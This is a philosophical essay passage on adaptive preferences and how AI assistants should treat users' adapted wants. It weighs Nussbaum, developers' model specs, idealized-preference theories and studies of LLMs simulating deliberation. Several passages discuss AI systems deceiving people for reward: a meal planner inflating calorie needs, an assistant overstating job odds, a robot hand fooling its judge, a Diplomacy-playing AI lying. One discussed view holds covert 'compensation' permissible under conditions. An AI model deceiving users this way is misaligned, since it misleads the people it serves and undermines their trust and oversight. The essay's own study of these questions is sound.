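Nussbaum first defended the list, in 1992, as an account of what makes a life human at all. By 1998 she had adopted a version of John Rawls's political liberalism, which holds that a state should rest on principles people can accept without giving up their own religion or philosophy. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, can agree that everyone should be able to read, whatever else they think a good life contains. But Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that her treatment of adaptive preferences did not change with the rest of her theory and still commits her to perfectionism.

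Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes people. It shows "primary recognition respect" by letting them live by their own convictions, and "secondary recognition respect" by also treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's state shows primary respect because it offers capabilities and lets people decline to use them. But it fails to show secondary respect if it officially declares what makes a life fully human, because it then tells dissenters that they have misunderstood their own lives. Terlazzo contrasts the US Constitution with the Declaration of Independence. The Constitution gives each state two senators, and a citizen can oppose this rule without the government having called her beliefs false. The Declaration holds it self-evident that all men are created equal, a claim about moral truth that divides citizens into those who are right and those who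 are wrong.

Nussbaum's political turn was supposed to remove this problem. Terlazzo thinks it returns through Nussbaum's idea of an "internal capability", the personal development someone needs before she can do something. A child who has never learned to read lacks this capability even in a library. In Terlazzo's view, some entries on Nussbaum's list also require a person to value what they describe. Someone brought up to think only of himself can't really care for others, however many people he lives among. If that is right, a woman who sees no value in an entry may lack the capability, so Nussbaum can't say that she had it and declined it. Her refusal would count only if she first agreed that what she was refusing was good.

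This is hardest on people who have already been deprived. Terlazzo imagines a woman who wants her genitals cut because she sincerely finds uncut genitals ugly. If she grew up with few choices, later gained many, thought hard about the matter and kept her view, then on Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, her preference stays adaptive for as long as she holds it. A woman from a privileged background could hold the same preference and still count as an authority on her own good.

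Nussbaum has a good answer to part of this. Terlazzo acknowledges that Nussbaum never says having a capability requires valuing it, and the argument confuses being able to value something with actually valuing it. A man who left the church at forty may understand what prayer offers and still not value it. So Nussbaum could ask only that people have had a real chance to appreciate each capability, and then accept what they decide. She could add that the state can leave a preference out of decisions about basic entitlements without judging anyone's life. For example, it builds a girls' school because many girls will want to attend, and a woman who thinks girls should stay at home is still free to think so.

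To give this answer, Nussbaum would have to stop calling preferences that conflict with her list "corrupt and mistaken", a phrase Terlazzo quotes from her book. She would also have to let a once-deprived woman's considered view count. Her position would then be close to Terlazzo's suggestion that a preference is adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to keep it after reflecting in better circumstances. The list would only indicate what might be interfering with the woman's thinking.

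The political half of the answer doesn't help an AI company much. Nussbaum can claim neutrality because her list governs what states must make available to citizens. An assistant that tells a woman she should want to eat more is making the kind of claim about her good that political liberalism avoids, not distributing entitlements. But Terlazzo's complaint is also about states. Individuals may think each other wrong about how to live, because they have freedom of conscience and don't owe everyone official recognition. A company falls somewhere between a state and an individual. It can't tax or imprison its users, and they can leave, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users isn't much like an individual giving an opinion.

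### Flourishing that users define for themselves

One response is to let each user set the standard. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) argues that AI research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also aim to help people flourish. The contributors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, wrote in a personal capacity. They want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that individuals and communities decide what the system should help them become.

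They distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, a user authorizes the system to hold her to her own higher-order goals. For example, she might want to save for a course and ask the system to stop her from buying clothes late at night. Under imposition, someone else defines or enforces the goals. The distinction works well for impulse buying, where a person's immediate and long-term wants conflict and she knows which she would rather follow.

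It works less well when her long-term wants have adapted too. If Jayamma had been asked to define her own flourishing, she might have described a house that ran smoothly and children with enough to eat, and not mentioned equal pay. The wife in Marilyn Friedman's example hates washing the dishes but wishes she were more obedient, so she already has a higher-order goal. An assistant that helped her meet that goal would be giving guidance she had consented to, but it would also be reinforcing what her upbringing taught her to want.

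Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that user authorship does not settle everything. They ask when an AI may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and what should happen if its view of her flourishing differs starkly from hers. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and who is accountable to whom if a system fails or disadvantages some group. They leave these questions open, acknowledging that none has a purely technical answer, but whether an AI should correct a person's adapted wants depends entirely on the answers.

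They also bring in an outside standard when they suggest measuring success by changes in users' autonomy, competence and sense of connection to others, or by whether users move from impulsive wants to reflective ones. A developer who trains a system to raise these scores has decided that autonomy is good for people, including people who would rather obey. Laukkonen and colleagues do accept that no one can align an AI from a "view from nowhere", and they name values that recur across many cultures, including safety, relationships, agency and taking part in a moral community. These values overlap considerably with Nussbaum's list.

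Laukkonen and colleagues think many bodies should set the standard. They imagine a market in which a parent buys a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity, while local groups write their own rules for a shared model. This would prevent any one company from setting the standard for everybody. But the hungry wife's village could also write a package, and it might write one with a rule that wives eat last. Laukkonen and colleagues stress that people must be free to leave one group's rules for another's, but a woman who has no money of her own and whose husband chose the package has little freedom to do so.

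### A thinner standard

In their June 2026 workshop paper, *Position*, Kazeev and Phan start from the opposite worry, that developers already defer too much to what people happen to value. They propose a minimum standard that every AI should meet, whatever its users prefer. The AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Once it meets this standard, it may adapt to the user's culture and to reasonable disagreements about values, such as how much weight to give family against career.

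Written as a problem in constrained optimization, which is how Kazeev and Phan describe it, the AI should choose the answer *a* that solves

maximize *C*(*a*, *g*), where *a* must be accurate, honest and lawful

Here *C* measures how well the answer serves the user's goal, *g*. If no answer satisfies all the constraints, the AI declines.

They make honesty a constraint because an AI graded only on results would learn that some lies work. People's inflated beliefs about their own prospects often keep them going. Exaggerating how well a treatment works makes patients more likely to take it, and leaving out encouraging facts can get someone to abandon a doomed business. The grade would depend only on whether the patient recovered or the owner saved money, so training would reward a lie whenever it worked better than an honest answer.

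Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of getting a better job if she applies. If the assistant tells her this, she applies 30% of the time and gets the job in 6% of cases. If it tells her that her chance is 60%, she applies 70% of the time and gets the job in 14% of cases. A developer who graded the assistant on jobs obtained would therefore be training it to lie. An assistant required to be honest could still point out that one in five is decent odds for an hour's work. If that raises her rate of applying to 40%, she gets the job in 8% of cases, which is 6 percentage points lower than if the assistant had lied.

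Kazeev and Phan call flattery and paternalism mirror images because both deceive people, flattery to win their approval and paternalism to improve their lives. If a developer builds an AI to correct adapted wants and rewards it only for moving people towards a standard of flourishing, the developer will also reward manipulation, however good the standard is.

The floor applies to some adapted preferences. An accurate assistant would correct Mina's false belief about promotion if it came up. Kazeev and Phan also consider it dishonest to leave things out strategically to please someone. India has had an equal-pay law since 1976, and an assistant would be dishonest by that standard if it kept quiet about the law because Jayamma seemed happier not discussing her wages.

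But the floor does not restrict which goals an assistant may serve. Kazeev and Phan note that one could grade advice about education on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave the choice to the user's goal. If a girl's goal is to leave school and help at home, competent advice helps her do that. An assistant could likewise tell the hungry wife the truth about nutrition, break no law, and then plan meals in which she eats least. In their paper's subtitle, Kazeev and Phan ask developers to align AI "to our aspirations, not our flaws", which assumes that people aspire to more than they choose. But in the slums where TECHO built its houses, people's aspirations themselves seem to have shrunk.

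Kazeev and Phan apply the entrenchment argument to a whole country. They cite a 2019 survey which found that 54% of citizens in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. They regard tolerance of such practices as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, and argue that an AI that helped everyone take part would strengthen those institutions. They expect accuracy and openness to work against corruption, because corruption relies on secrecy. Accuracy and openness would help Jayamma less, since nobody needed to hide from her that the men earned more.

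They also want the floor to stop an AI from endorsing wife-beating or the physical punishment of children, but the four thin requirements don't seem to be enough for that. By their own figures, hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An AI could state the evidence of harm accurately and still help a parent whose goal was obedience. Ruling that out requires the further premise that the child's welfare counts for more than the parent's goal. This premise is easy to accept, but it belongs to a thicker standard than the one they set out.

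### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers have already had to choose. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of how they should behave, to which several Claude models contributed. Claude should give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. It may voice a concern about a decision within the user's own life, but should then respect her choice.

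Askell and colleagues judge dependence by a test of idealized preference, under which reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources. Claude should not tell even white lies, though it may keep its opinions to itself. They also warn against lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance and against condescending to people about their ability to make informed decisions.

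So Anthropic combines an outside standard with deference and leaves the model to balance them case by case. In one of its coding examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude should mention any others it notices without necessarily fixing them. By analogy, an assistant could help Jayamma stretch her wages and mention once that the kiln may owe her the same pay as the men. But it's unclear how much a disputed want resembles a bug, because a programmer nearly always wants working code, whereas Jayamma may not agree that anything is wrong.

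For an account of flourishing, Askell and colleagues point Claude to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. They mention that people generally see flattery and isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. These examples are sensible, but accumulated wisdom also includes a lot of advice to wives to put their husbands first, so the model needs some way to separate the good advice from the bad.

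Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The standard would then come from outside the company. It would also cover more than Khader's minimal idea of flourishing, because the Universal Declaration includes a right to equal pay for equal work. But human rights mainly govern what states and employers owe people, and they don't settle how hard an assistant may press someone who isn't asking for what she is owed.

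OpenAI publishes a similar document that puts more emphasis on the user's control. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, said that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". They should also try to understand the user's goals and give critical feedback. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that developers or users can change, and tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and relate to teenagers.

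Avoiding an agenda is a reasonable rule for political questions, but it is unclear how to apply it to adapted wants. If Jayamma asks about budgeting, an assistant that raises equal pay could be steering her, and one that doesn't could be withholding critical feedback. The rule on false premises would help Mina, but it wouldn't help the hungry wife if all her beliefs about food were true.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules, with some outside help. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about 1,000 demographically representative participants drafted principles for an Anthropic model, and the resulting model showed less social bias with no loss of performance. They also report that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its rules to match their views, but rejected some proposals as too risky. Consultation gives people other than engineers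 a say in the standard. However, it can't guarantee a better standard for people with adapted wants, because adapted wants will be as common on a representative panel as they are among the public.

### An assistant that works around its user

A developer might hope to avoid this argument by personalizing the assistant to each user's values and separately checking that users end up healthy or solvent. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, explain why these two aims can interact badly. In their example, an AI helps a doctor diagnose patients, and its developers reward it when the final diagnosis is accurate. The doctor also wants to perform interesting operations, so she tends to judge patients sicker than they are. If the AI reports truthfully, the final diagnosis is too severe. The AI therefore earns more reward by reporting patients as healthier than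 they are, to offset her exaggeration.

An AI can learn to adjust to a human's behavior without anyone programming it to. Its reward depends on the combination of what it does and what the human does, so when the human acts differently from an ideal partner, the AI's best action may change. An AI that learns from reward will tend to find the new one. Swaminathan and Danks call this "compensation", after the way people in a team take on extra work when they expect a colleague to fall short.

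The argument has an unpleasant result when applied to the hungry wife. Suppose she needs 2,100 calories a day, always gives away 30% of the food meant for her, and uses a meal planner whose developers reward it when users are well nourished. If it plans 2,100 calories for her, she eats only 1,470, but if it lies and tells her she needs 3,000, she gives away 900 and eats the 2,100 she needs. The lie gets her enough food without correcting her want.

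Training the AI to learn the user's real goal, and rewarding it for serving that goal, would reduce compensation. Swaminathan and Danks doubt that this would end compensation entirely, because systems infer people's goals only roughly. But the better the training worked, the more the planner would help her go hungry.

No one knows how often deployed assistants quietly compensate for a partner's values. Swaminathan and Danks show that this can be the best strategy, but the real systems they describe deceived people for reward and were not compensating for anyone's values. One AI held a robot hand in front of a ball so that the human judge thought the hand had grasped the ball, and another lied to its allies to win the board game Diplomacy.

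Swaminathan and Danks do not think compensation is always wrong. They hold that developers may permissibly build it in if five conditions are met:

1. There is good evidence that the user's values harm someone, who may be the user herself.
2. There is good reason to believe that a reasonable person in the position of whoever is harmed would consent if told in advance.
3. The external goal has much more moral weight than the user's goal and is realistically achievable.
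4. The AI compensates no more than it needs to.
5. The AI actively limits the bad effects of compensating.

These conditions suit the doctor's case, since patients would surely agree to accurate diagnoses, but they are harder to apply to the wife's. Whether a "reasonable" woman in her position would consent depends on whether reasonable women can believe that wives should eat last, so applying the condition requires the disputed standard. Comparing the moral weight of her nutrition with that of her values also requires it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the lie in any case, and Colburn's objection to covert influence also counts against it.

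There are also practical objections. Swaminathan and Danks warn of a spiral in which the user senses she is missing her goal and tries harder, leading the system to compensate more. The wife might notice she has more food than usual and give away 40%. If she discovers what the planner has been doing, she may stop trusting it about anything, including her children's health.

### Is a tailored standard still an imposed one?

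The political scientist James Scott studied what happens when planners apply one idea of improvement to people and places they understand poorly. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, usually spruce. The rows were easy to count and harvest, and the first generation of trees grew well. Later generations did badly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. Local people also lost the grazing and firewood the old forest had provided. Scott calls the planners' confidence "high modernism" and traces similar failures in planned cities and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. He thought the worst disasters also required a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist.

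There is a good case that a personal assistant would be nothing like this. Scott's planners failed largely because they ignored local, practical knowledge, which he calls *metis*. An assistant can ask about a woman's landlord, her shifts and her mother-in-law, and adapt its advice to her answers. She can argue with it, ignore it or switch it off, whereas the Tanzanian villagers could not refuse the army. If the standard is as general as Nussbaum's, two women may also meet it in different ways.

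The opposing argument is that tailoring changes how an AI steers each person but not the goal it steers them toward. If a company decides that paid work is better than housework, its assistant could recommend evening classes to one woman and a job in a cousin's shop to another. A million women would move toward paid work, each for reasons that seemed personal to her. Local knowledge would make the company's standard more effective without making it any more their own. The planner that tells the wife she needs 3,000 calories uses the kind of detail that Scott's foresters lacked. If AI systems are as persuasive as experiments suggest, a company may not need force to impose its standard.

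Tailoring also makes the standard harder to see. When officials moved villagers into straight rows of houses, the villagers knew it was happening to all of them and could complain together. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that China openly requires AI systems to reflect "core socialist values", so a Chinese user at least knows there is an official standard. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Published rules help, but they state general principles, and a user can't tell from them what her own assistant has left out.

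The right answer seems to depend less on how closely the advice fits the user than on whether she can discover the standard and reject it. One developer's assistant might tell the hungry wife that it was built to encourage women to eat enough, explain why, and let her turn that off. She would then be facing an outside opinion, like a poster in a clinic. Another developer's assistant might pursue the same goal through its choice of recipes and a well-timed compliment, and never mention it. She and her neighbours would have to compare their conversations to notice the pattern.

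## Can an AI follow what a person would want under better conditions?

A designer who does not want to impose an outside standard could try having the assistant set aside a user's current wants only in favour of her idealized preferences, meaning what she would want under better conditions. If this worked, the assistant could help Jayamma get fair pay on her own authority, and no company would have to decide what is good for her.

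People already judge some of their own views by what they would think under better conditions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people's immediate judgments can differ systematically from the ones they make after reflecting, learning more or living with the consequences. It is hard to say which changes would make a person a better judge of her own good without turning her into a different person.

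### Four versions of a wiser self

The economist John Harsanyi held that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good or bad for her, but he also thought that people often want irrational things. As Nussbaum explains, he therefore distinguished the preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her "true preferences". Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

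The philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person reflects clearly and repeatedly on the available facts, and the desires that survive or arise count as rational. To keep values out of the process, Brandt ruled out evaluative language, rewards and punishments, artificially induced moods and the influence of anyone's prestige. He expected this reflection to remove desires that come from false beliefs, untypical examples, early deprivation, or attitudes that a culture passes on without experience to support them.

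In two 1986 papers, Peter Railton treated a person's better-informed self as an adviser. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows all about Lonnie's body and situation, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which may differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. For example, a woman who knew all of employment law would not need a legal advice centre, but she would want her uninformed self to visit one.

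The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related goal for a future, very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so an AI that serves Fred's "volition" gives him box B. Yudkowsky extended the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act for humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He also distinguished extrapolations by their distance from the person, from results she would agree with soon after hearing them explained to results she would find incomprehensible.

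### Jayamma with all the facts

To apply Harsanyi's test, the assistant would first tell Jayamma about India's equal-pay law, whether anyone enforces it at brick kilns, and what happened to women elsewhere who complained. She already knew the men earned more, but she believed this would never change. If that belief was false and was her only reason for not minding the difference, these facts might be enough to change how she felt.

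Facts can greatly help people whose main problem is ignorance, such as the malnourished women of the desert village. Nussbaum compares this sort of correction to giving someone glasses. It helps a woman see her situation more clearly while still letting her pursue her own aims.

Jayamma probably needed more than information and careful reasoning. In Nussbaum's description, women like her had to come to see their situation as bad, and then to see themselves as citizens with a right to a better one. A table of wages might help Jayamma see that her situation is bad, but she could know every figure in it and still think women ought to be content with less. Careful reasoning might not change that belief either, because it needn't contradict anything else she thinks.

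Brandt's therapy seems more promising, since the idea that low pay is a woman's lot looks like an attitude that a culture passes on by example. But his rules would stop the assistant from telling Jayamma that her pay is unfair, because "unfair" is evaluative language. If she thought the assistant was cleverer than she was, even offering an opinion might break his rule about prestige. The therapy would also have to create a desire in Jayamma, whereas in Brandt's example of early deprivation it only had to weaken one. The man in that example was wealthy, but growing up poor and fatherless in the Depression had left him wanting money too much, and he saved so obsessively that he ate stale bread.

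Railton's adviser is the most practical of the four. Jayamma-Plus would know whether the kiln owner was likely to dismiss anyone who complained. If he was, she might want Jayamma to keep quiet for now and look for other work, but to accept equal pay if it ever came without risk. An assistant that reasoned like this would be less likely to mistake a constraint for a defect in what Jayamma wants. But Jayamma-Plus starts from Jayamma's own motives, so if Jayamma sincerely values being a woman who makes no demands, complete knowledge of the kiln may not change that.

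Seeing examples may do more than learning facts to change wants that come from habit and low self-regard. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made videos with the Self-Employed Women's Association in Ahmedabad. Datania said that when poor women saw other poor women employed as health workers, they gained confidence that they could learn to do the same. Nussbaum agrees that such videos help women choose well, partly by raising their self-worth. But she points out that other videos can teach women to hide away at home or to think they were made for abuse. Both kinds of video change wants by example, so we can't tell from the method alone which change is a correction.

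An assistant would face the same difficulty in choosing which true stories to tell Jayamma. It might know of ten women who won equal pay and ten who lost their jobs after asking for it, and her "informed" preference could depend on which group she heard about first.

### A different upbringing

If information isn't enough, an AI could try to predict what Jayamma would want if she had grown up differently. If she had gone to a good school with girls who all expected careers, she would very probably want equal pay, but she might also look down on kiln work and wish she had never had children. An assistant that acted on all these wishes would be serving a woman who has little in common with Jayamma besides her ancestry.

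The AI would also have to decide which upbringing to imagine. A childhood among trade unionists might lead Jayamma to demand equal pay, one in a convent might leave her indifferent to money, and one in a rich family might convince her that kiln workers get what they deserve. The AI can't tell from her actual wants which of these is the improved version. A designer who chose the unionists' home would presumably choose it for teaching people to care about fair wages, and would then be relying on the judgment that idealization was supposed to make unnecessary. Railton's device doesn't remove the problem, because even if the other Jayamma only gave advice, that advice would reflect her upbringing.

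Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement may partly solve this problem. If Jayamma would want enough to eat after almost any upbringing, the AI doesn't have to choose which upbringing to go by. This works better for basic needs such as food and clean water than for equal pay, which the convent girl and the rich man's daughter might both ignore for different reasons.

A cautious designer could also restrict the assistant to acting on wishes that Jayamma would accept after a brief explanation. This would keep it from acting on the wishes of an idealized Jayamma who is very different from the real one. But it would do least for people whose wants have adapted most deeply, because the wishes that would help them are furthest from the ones they have.

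### Values inside the test

Gabriel's doubts about informed preferences concerned people with self-destructive or malicious aims. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, discusses women who want to be servile. Superson argues that the traditional informed desire tests, which require conditions such as full information and the absence of psychosis, do not exclude such desires.

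Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She could learn everything about other marriages and carry on as before, since her deference needn't depend on any mistake about them.

Superson proposes adding a condition inspired by Kant, so that the test asks what a woman would want if she appreciated her equal worth. Superson argues that such a woman would find it irrational to adopt deformed desires. The hungry wife might still give up food because she loved her sons, but not because she thought a wife mattered less.

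This condition assumes much less than a list of ten capabilities. The assistant would need to believe only that the wife matters as much as her husband, and would need no opinion about play or paid work. But that belief is about value, and the wife may not share it. Superson's defenders could say that equal worth is a fact, so a woman who doesn't appreciate it is badly informed. But then moral truths count as information, and whoever supplies the information has to decide which moral claims are true.

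Nussbaum argues that Brandt's and Harsanyi's accounts already relied on value judgments. Brandt's ban on authority and reward in his therapy expresses the value of independence, though he called the therapy value-free. He also thought the therapy would cure adults of caring intensely about their parents' attitudes, because he considered it a mistake to think those attitudes crucially important, but whether it is a mistake depends on what a person values. Brandt expected the therapy to remove prejudices against refuse collectors and mixed marriages because he thought people would not acquire them without cultural teaching. Nussbaum replies that people may also need such teaching to acquire a concern for the poor or a love of free speech.

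Harsanyi's "state of mind most conducive to rational choice" has a similar problem. If it only means being calm and sober, Jayamma may already have been in it. To conclude that she wasn't, one has to add that a rational chooser is free from traditional hierarchy and has a sense of her own dignity. Nussbaum thinks these are good additions. She thinks people's judgments about basic political principles are more reliable when they are informed, unafraid and not desperately poor, and she expects those judgments to agree largely with her list. She objects only to the pretence that anyone can get this result without relying on values. If she is right, idealization still depends on an outside standard, but uses it to choose the conditions of judgment instead of the outcome.

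### What a preference theorist can say

The best defence of idealization is that some conditions make anyone's account of what she wants more reliable, whatever she goes on to say. A judge would distrust a woman's testimony if her attacker stood beside her while she gave it, and wouldn't need a theory of the good life to do so. With the threat gone, she might say that she wants to leave her husband or that she wants to stay. This defence works well for fear and false belief, which account for most of what went wrong for Vasanti. It is less convincing for a sense of equal worth, because requiring a person to have one rules out some answers in advance.

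A preference theorist can also give up idealization. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends a desire-satisfaction account that counts a person's actual desires. Critics say some desires are too ill-informed or badly cultivated to count. Heathwood replies that each supposedly defective desire either isn't really defective or is defective in a way the theory allows for, as when satisfying it would frustrate several other desires.

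Jayamma supported her children from her own wages and presumably wanted them to eat well. Accepting low pay made this harder. An assistant could therefore suggest equal pay as a means to something she already wants, without imagining what a wiser Jayamma would want. It could check its reasoning by asking what she would do with the money. For a designer, appealing to a person's existing goals is probably the most useful idea in the debate about informed preferences.

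Checking a person's wants against each other doesn't help if they have all adapted together. The hungry wife wants little food for herself, wants her sons to eat well and wants to be a good wife, and these wants fit together. A theorist who counts only her actual desires must accept that she is doing well if she gets all this. Yudkowsky's method could make matters worse. Marilyn Friedman describes a woman who washes the dishes reluctantly and wishes she were an obedient wife, and the method could move her closer to being one.

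### Endorsing where a want came from

An assistant could ask whether Jayamma accepts how she came to want what she does, instead of asking what she would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test of this kind developed by John Christman. In his earlier version, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. In his later version, a desire is authentic if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history. By alienation he means judging the desire negatively or reacting to it with negative emotion.

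The assistant might ask Jayamma how girls in her community learned to expect less than their brothers, and how she feels about it now. Her acceptance of low pay would fail Christman's test if the memory made her angry at that acceptance, and would pass if she said that this was the right way to bring up girls.

Paul Benson objected that people can absorb a norm so deeply that they wouldn't have resisted it even if they had watched themselves absorb it. His example was the successful student who spends so much time and money on her looks. The same difficulty arises for Jayamma, because she would judge her upbringing by values she learned from it.

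Some feminist philosophers respond by including a person's circumstances in the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana argues that an autonomous person must have a wide range of options, and Natalie Stoljar argues that the person must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss. On these accounts, a woman in bad enough circumstances isn't autonomous, however clearly she thinks.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, objects that treating oppression as enough to remove a person's autonomy invites paternalism towards the oppressed. Philosophers commonly use autonomy to mark the choices that others should not override, so the people with the fewest options would lose their protection against interference.

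Clara doesn't ask for a raise because she fears being fired. If an oppressive norm at her workplace punishes women who ask, she can't defy it without loss, so by Stoljar's criterion she isn't autonomous. An assistant instructed to defer only to autonomous choices might then press her to ask, although she understands the danger far better than it does.

Khader is cautious mostly because of what paternalism does to the people it is meant to help. She cites Uma Narayan's account of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts money because of their visible purity. Restricting beauty treatments might reduce sexism but also deprive disabled women of a way to resist the idea that they have no sexuality. Oppressed people who oppose a reform have often noticed a drawback that the reformers can't see, and reformers who override them never learn of it.

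A defender of Oshana or Stoljar could reply that bad circumstances are a reason to improve those circumstances, not to override anyone. That would protect Clara. But then a designer could no longer use a lack of autonomy to determine when the assistant may stop deferring, which is what the designer wanted from the theory.

### Holding to old values or following new ones

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers a personal AI adviser guided by the user's own aspirations. The adviser would build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, using interviews, questionnaires and perhaps her online behaviour. It would then give the advice that seemed most likely to narrow the gap. For example, if a lapsed vegetarian who still hopes to be a strict one asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked, the adviser would encourage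 her to decline.

A person may tell her AI adviser that she no longer cares about being a vegetarian. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because her old values have become hard to live by. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, which gets in the way of growth, or it can "chase the horizon" and accept every revision, which may indulge weakness of will or a passing whim. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem. It is worse when a person's picture of who she hopes to be is vague or contradictory, because the adviser must then guess at values she doesn't yet hold.

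Lang proposes that the adviser and user reason about such changes together, each explaining their view to the other. By default, the adviser supports the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, though the user can challenge them. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated, and if the matter remains unclear, it leaves its models unchanged.

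This would protect people from their own whims, but it would also favour whatever values they held when they started using the adviser. Suppose Jayamma comes home from a meeting of kiln workers and announces that the owner has been robbing her for years. Because her view has changed so much and so suddenly, the adviser might ask her to defend it, although it had never asked her to defend her acceptance of the lower wage.

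Lang recognizes that a person's endorsed values can be worse than her impulses, and gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser that supported Huck's considered opinion would have told him to hand Jim over. It could ask him why he hesitated, but it would need some idea that slavery is wrong to tell him that his hesitation was the better guide. Lang's adviser is supposed to tell a user only what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, so it isn't supposed to make that judgment for him.

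Even this may influence her too much. Lang warns that people who think a machine knows them better than they know themselves may accept false claims about their values, and that the claims may then come true. If an adviser told Jayamma that deep down she had always valued family above money, she might start living that way, and its model of her would appear to have been right.

### How well language models predict considered views

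Even if philosophers agreed on which conditions count as better, an AI would still have to predict what a person would want under them. Researchers can test a modest version of this ability with deliberative polls. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes these polls as a way to find out what a representative group would think with the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Organizers survey people, help them deliberate, and survey them again. Average opinions often change substantially between the two surveys.

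In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 American voters. They gave language models 13 facts about each participant, such as age, party and education, and asked the models to answer as that person would, before and after reading balanced briefings on policy. One set of questions measured hostility towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 10.

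| | Average change in hostility after the briefings |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The real participants became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Those simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama became less hostile, but the change was five to seven times too large, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models relied on their own stereotypes of each person instead of reasoning from the briefings.

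When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, simulated hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. That is more than three times the change in real people who had read about the issues, so a simulated change of mind may have little to do with what the simulated person has learned. The real participants also met for discussions, so the comparison is not quite even, but Wali and Tayyab report consistent results when they showed the models other participants' simulated answers.

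Newer models have similar problems. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6-sol, on eight policy questions from South Korean surveys. GPT-6-sol played 640 invented citizens. Within each demographic group, the simulated share favouring a position differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51. Giving the model a full life story for each citizen worked no better than giving it four demographic facts.

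Jang and colleagues then had the simulated citizens debate. Many changed sides, but in five of the six models the groups' final opinions were nearly the same when each citizen saw only its own earlier remarks. The researchers also built agents from the records of 498 real people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. These agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

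One of their findings bears on the Anchoring Problem. About half of the simulated citizens changed sides when the researchers didn't state the citizens' starting positions, but far fewer did when a single line restated them. So whether a simulated Jayamma came to want equal pay might depend on whether the developer had told the model that she used not to mind unequal pay.

These experiments concerned political opinions and groups of strangers. A personal assistant would know much more about its user after months of conversation, and might predict her views better. But the researchers could check their predictions against what people said after deliberating. A developer who predicts what Jayamma would want under better conditions can't do that, because she has never lived in them. The developer could improve her conditions and ask her, but by then the assistant would already have acted on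 its guess.

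## Can a person's later approval justify changing what they want?

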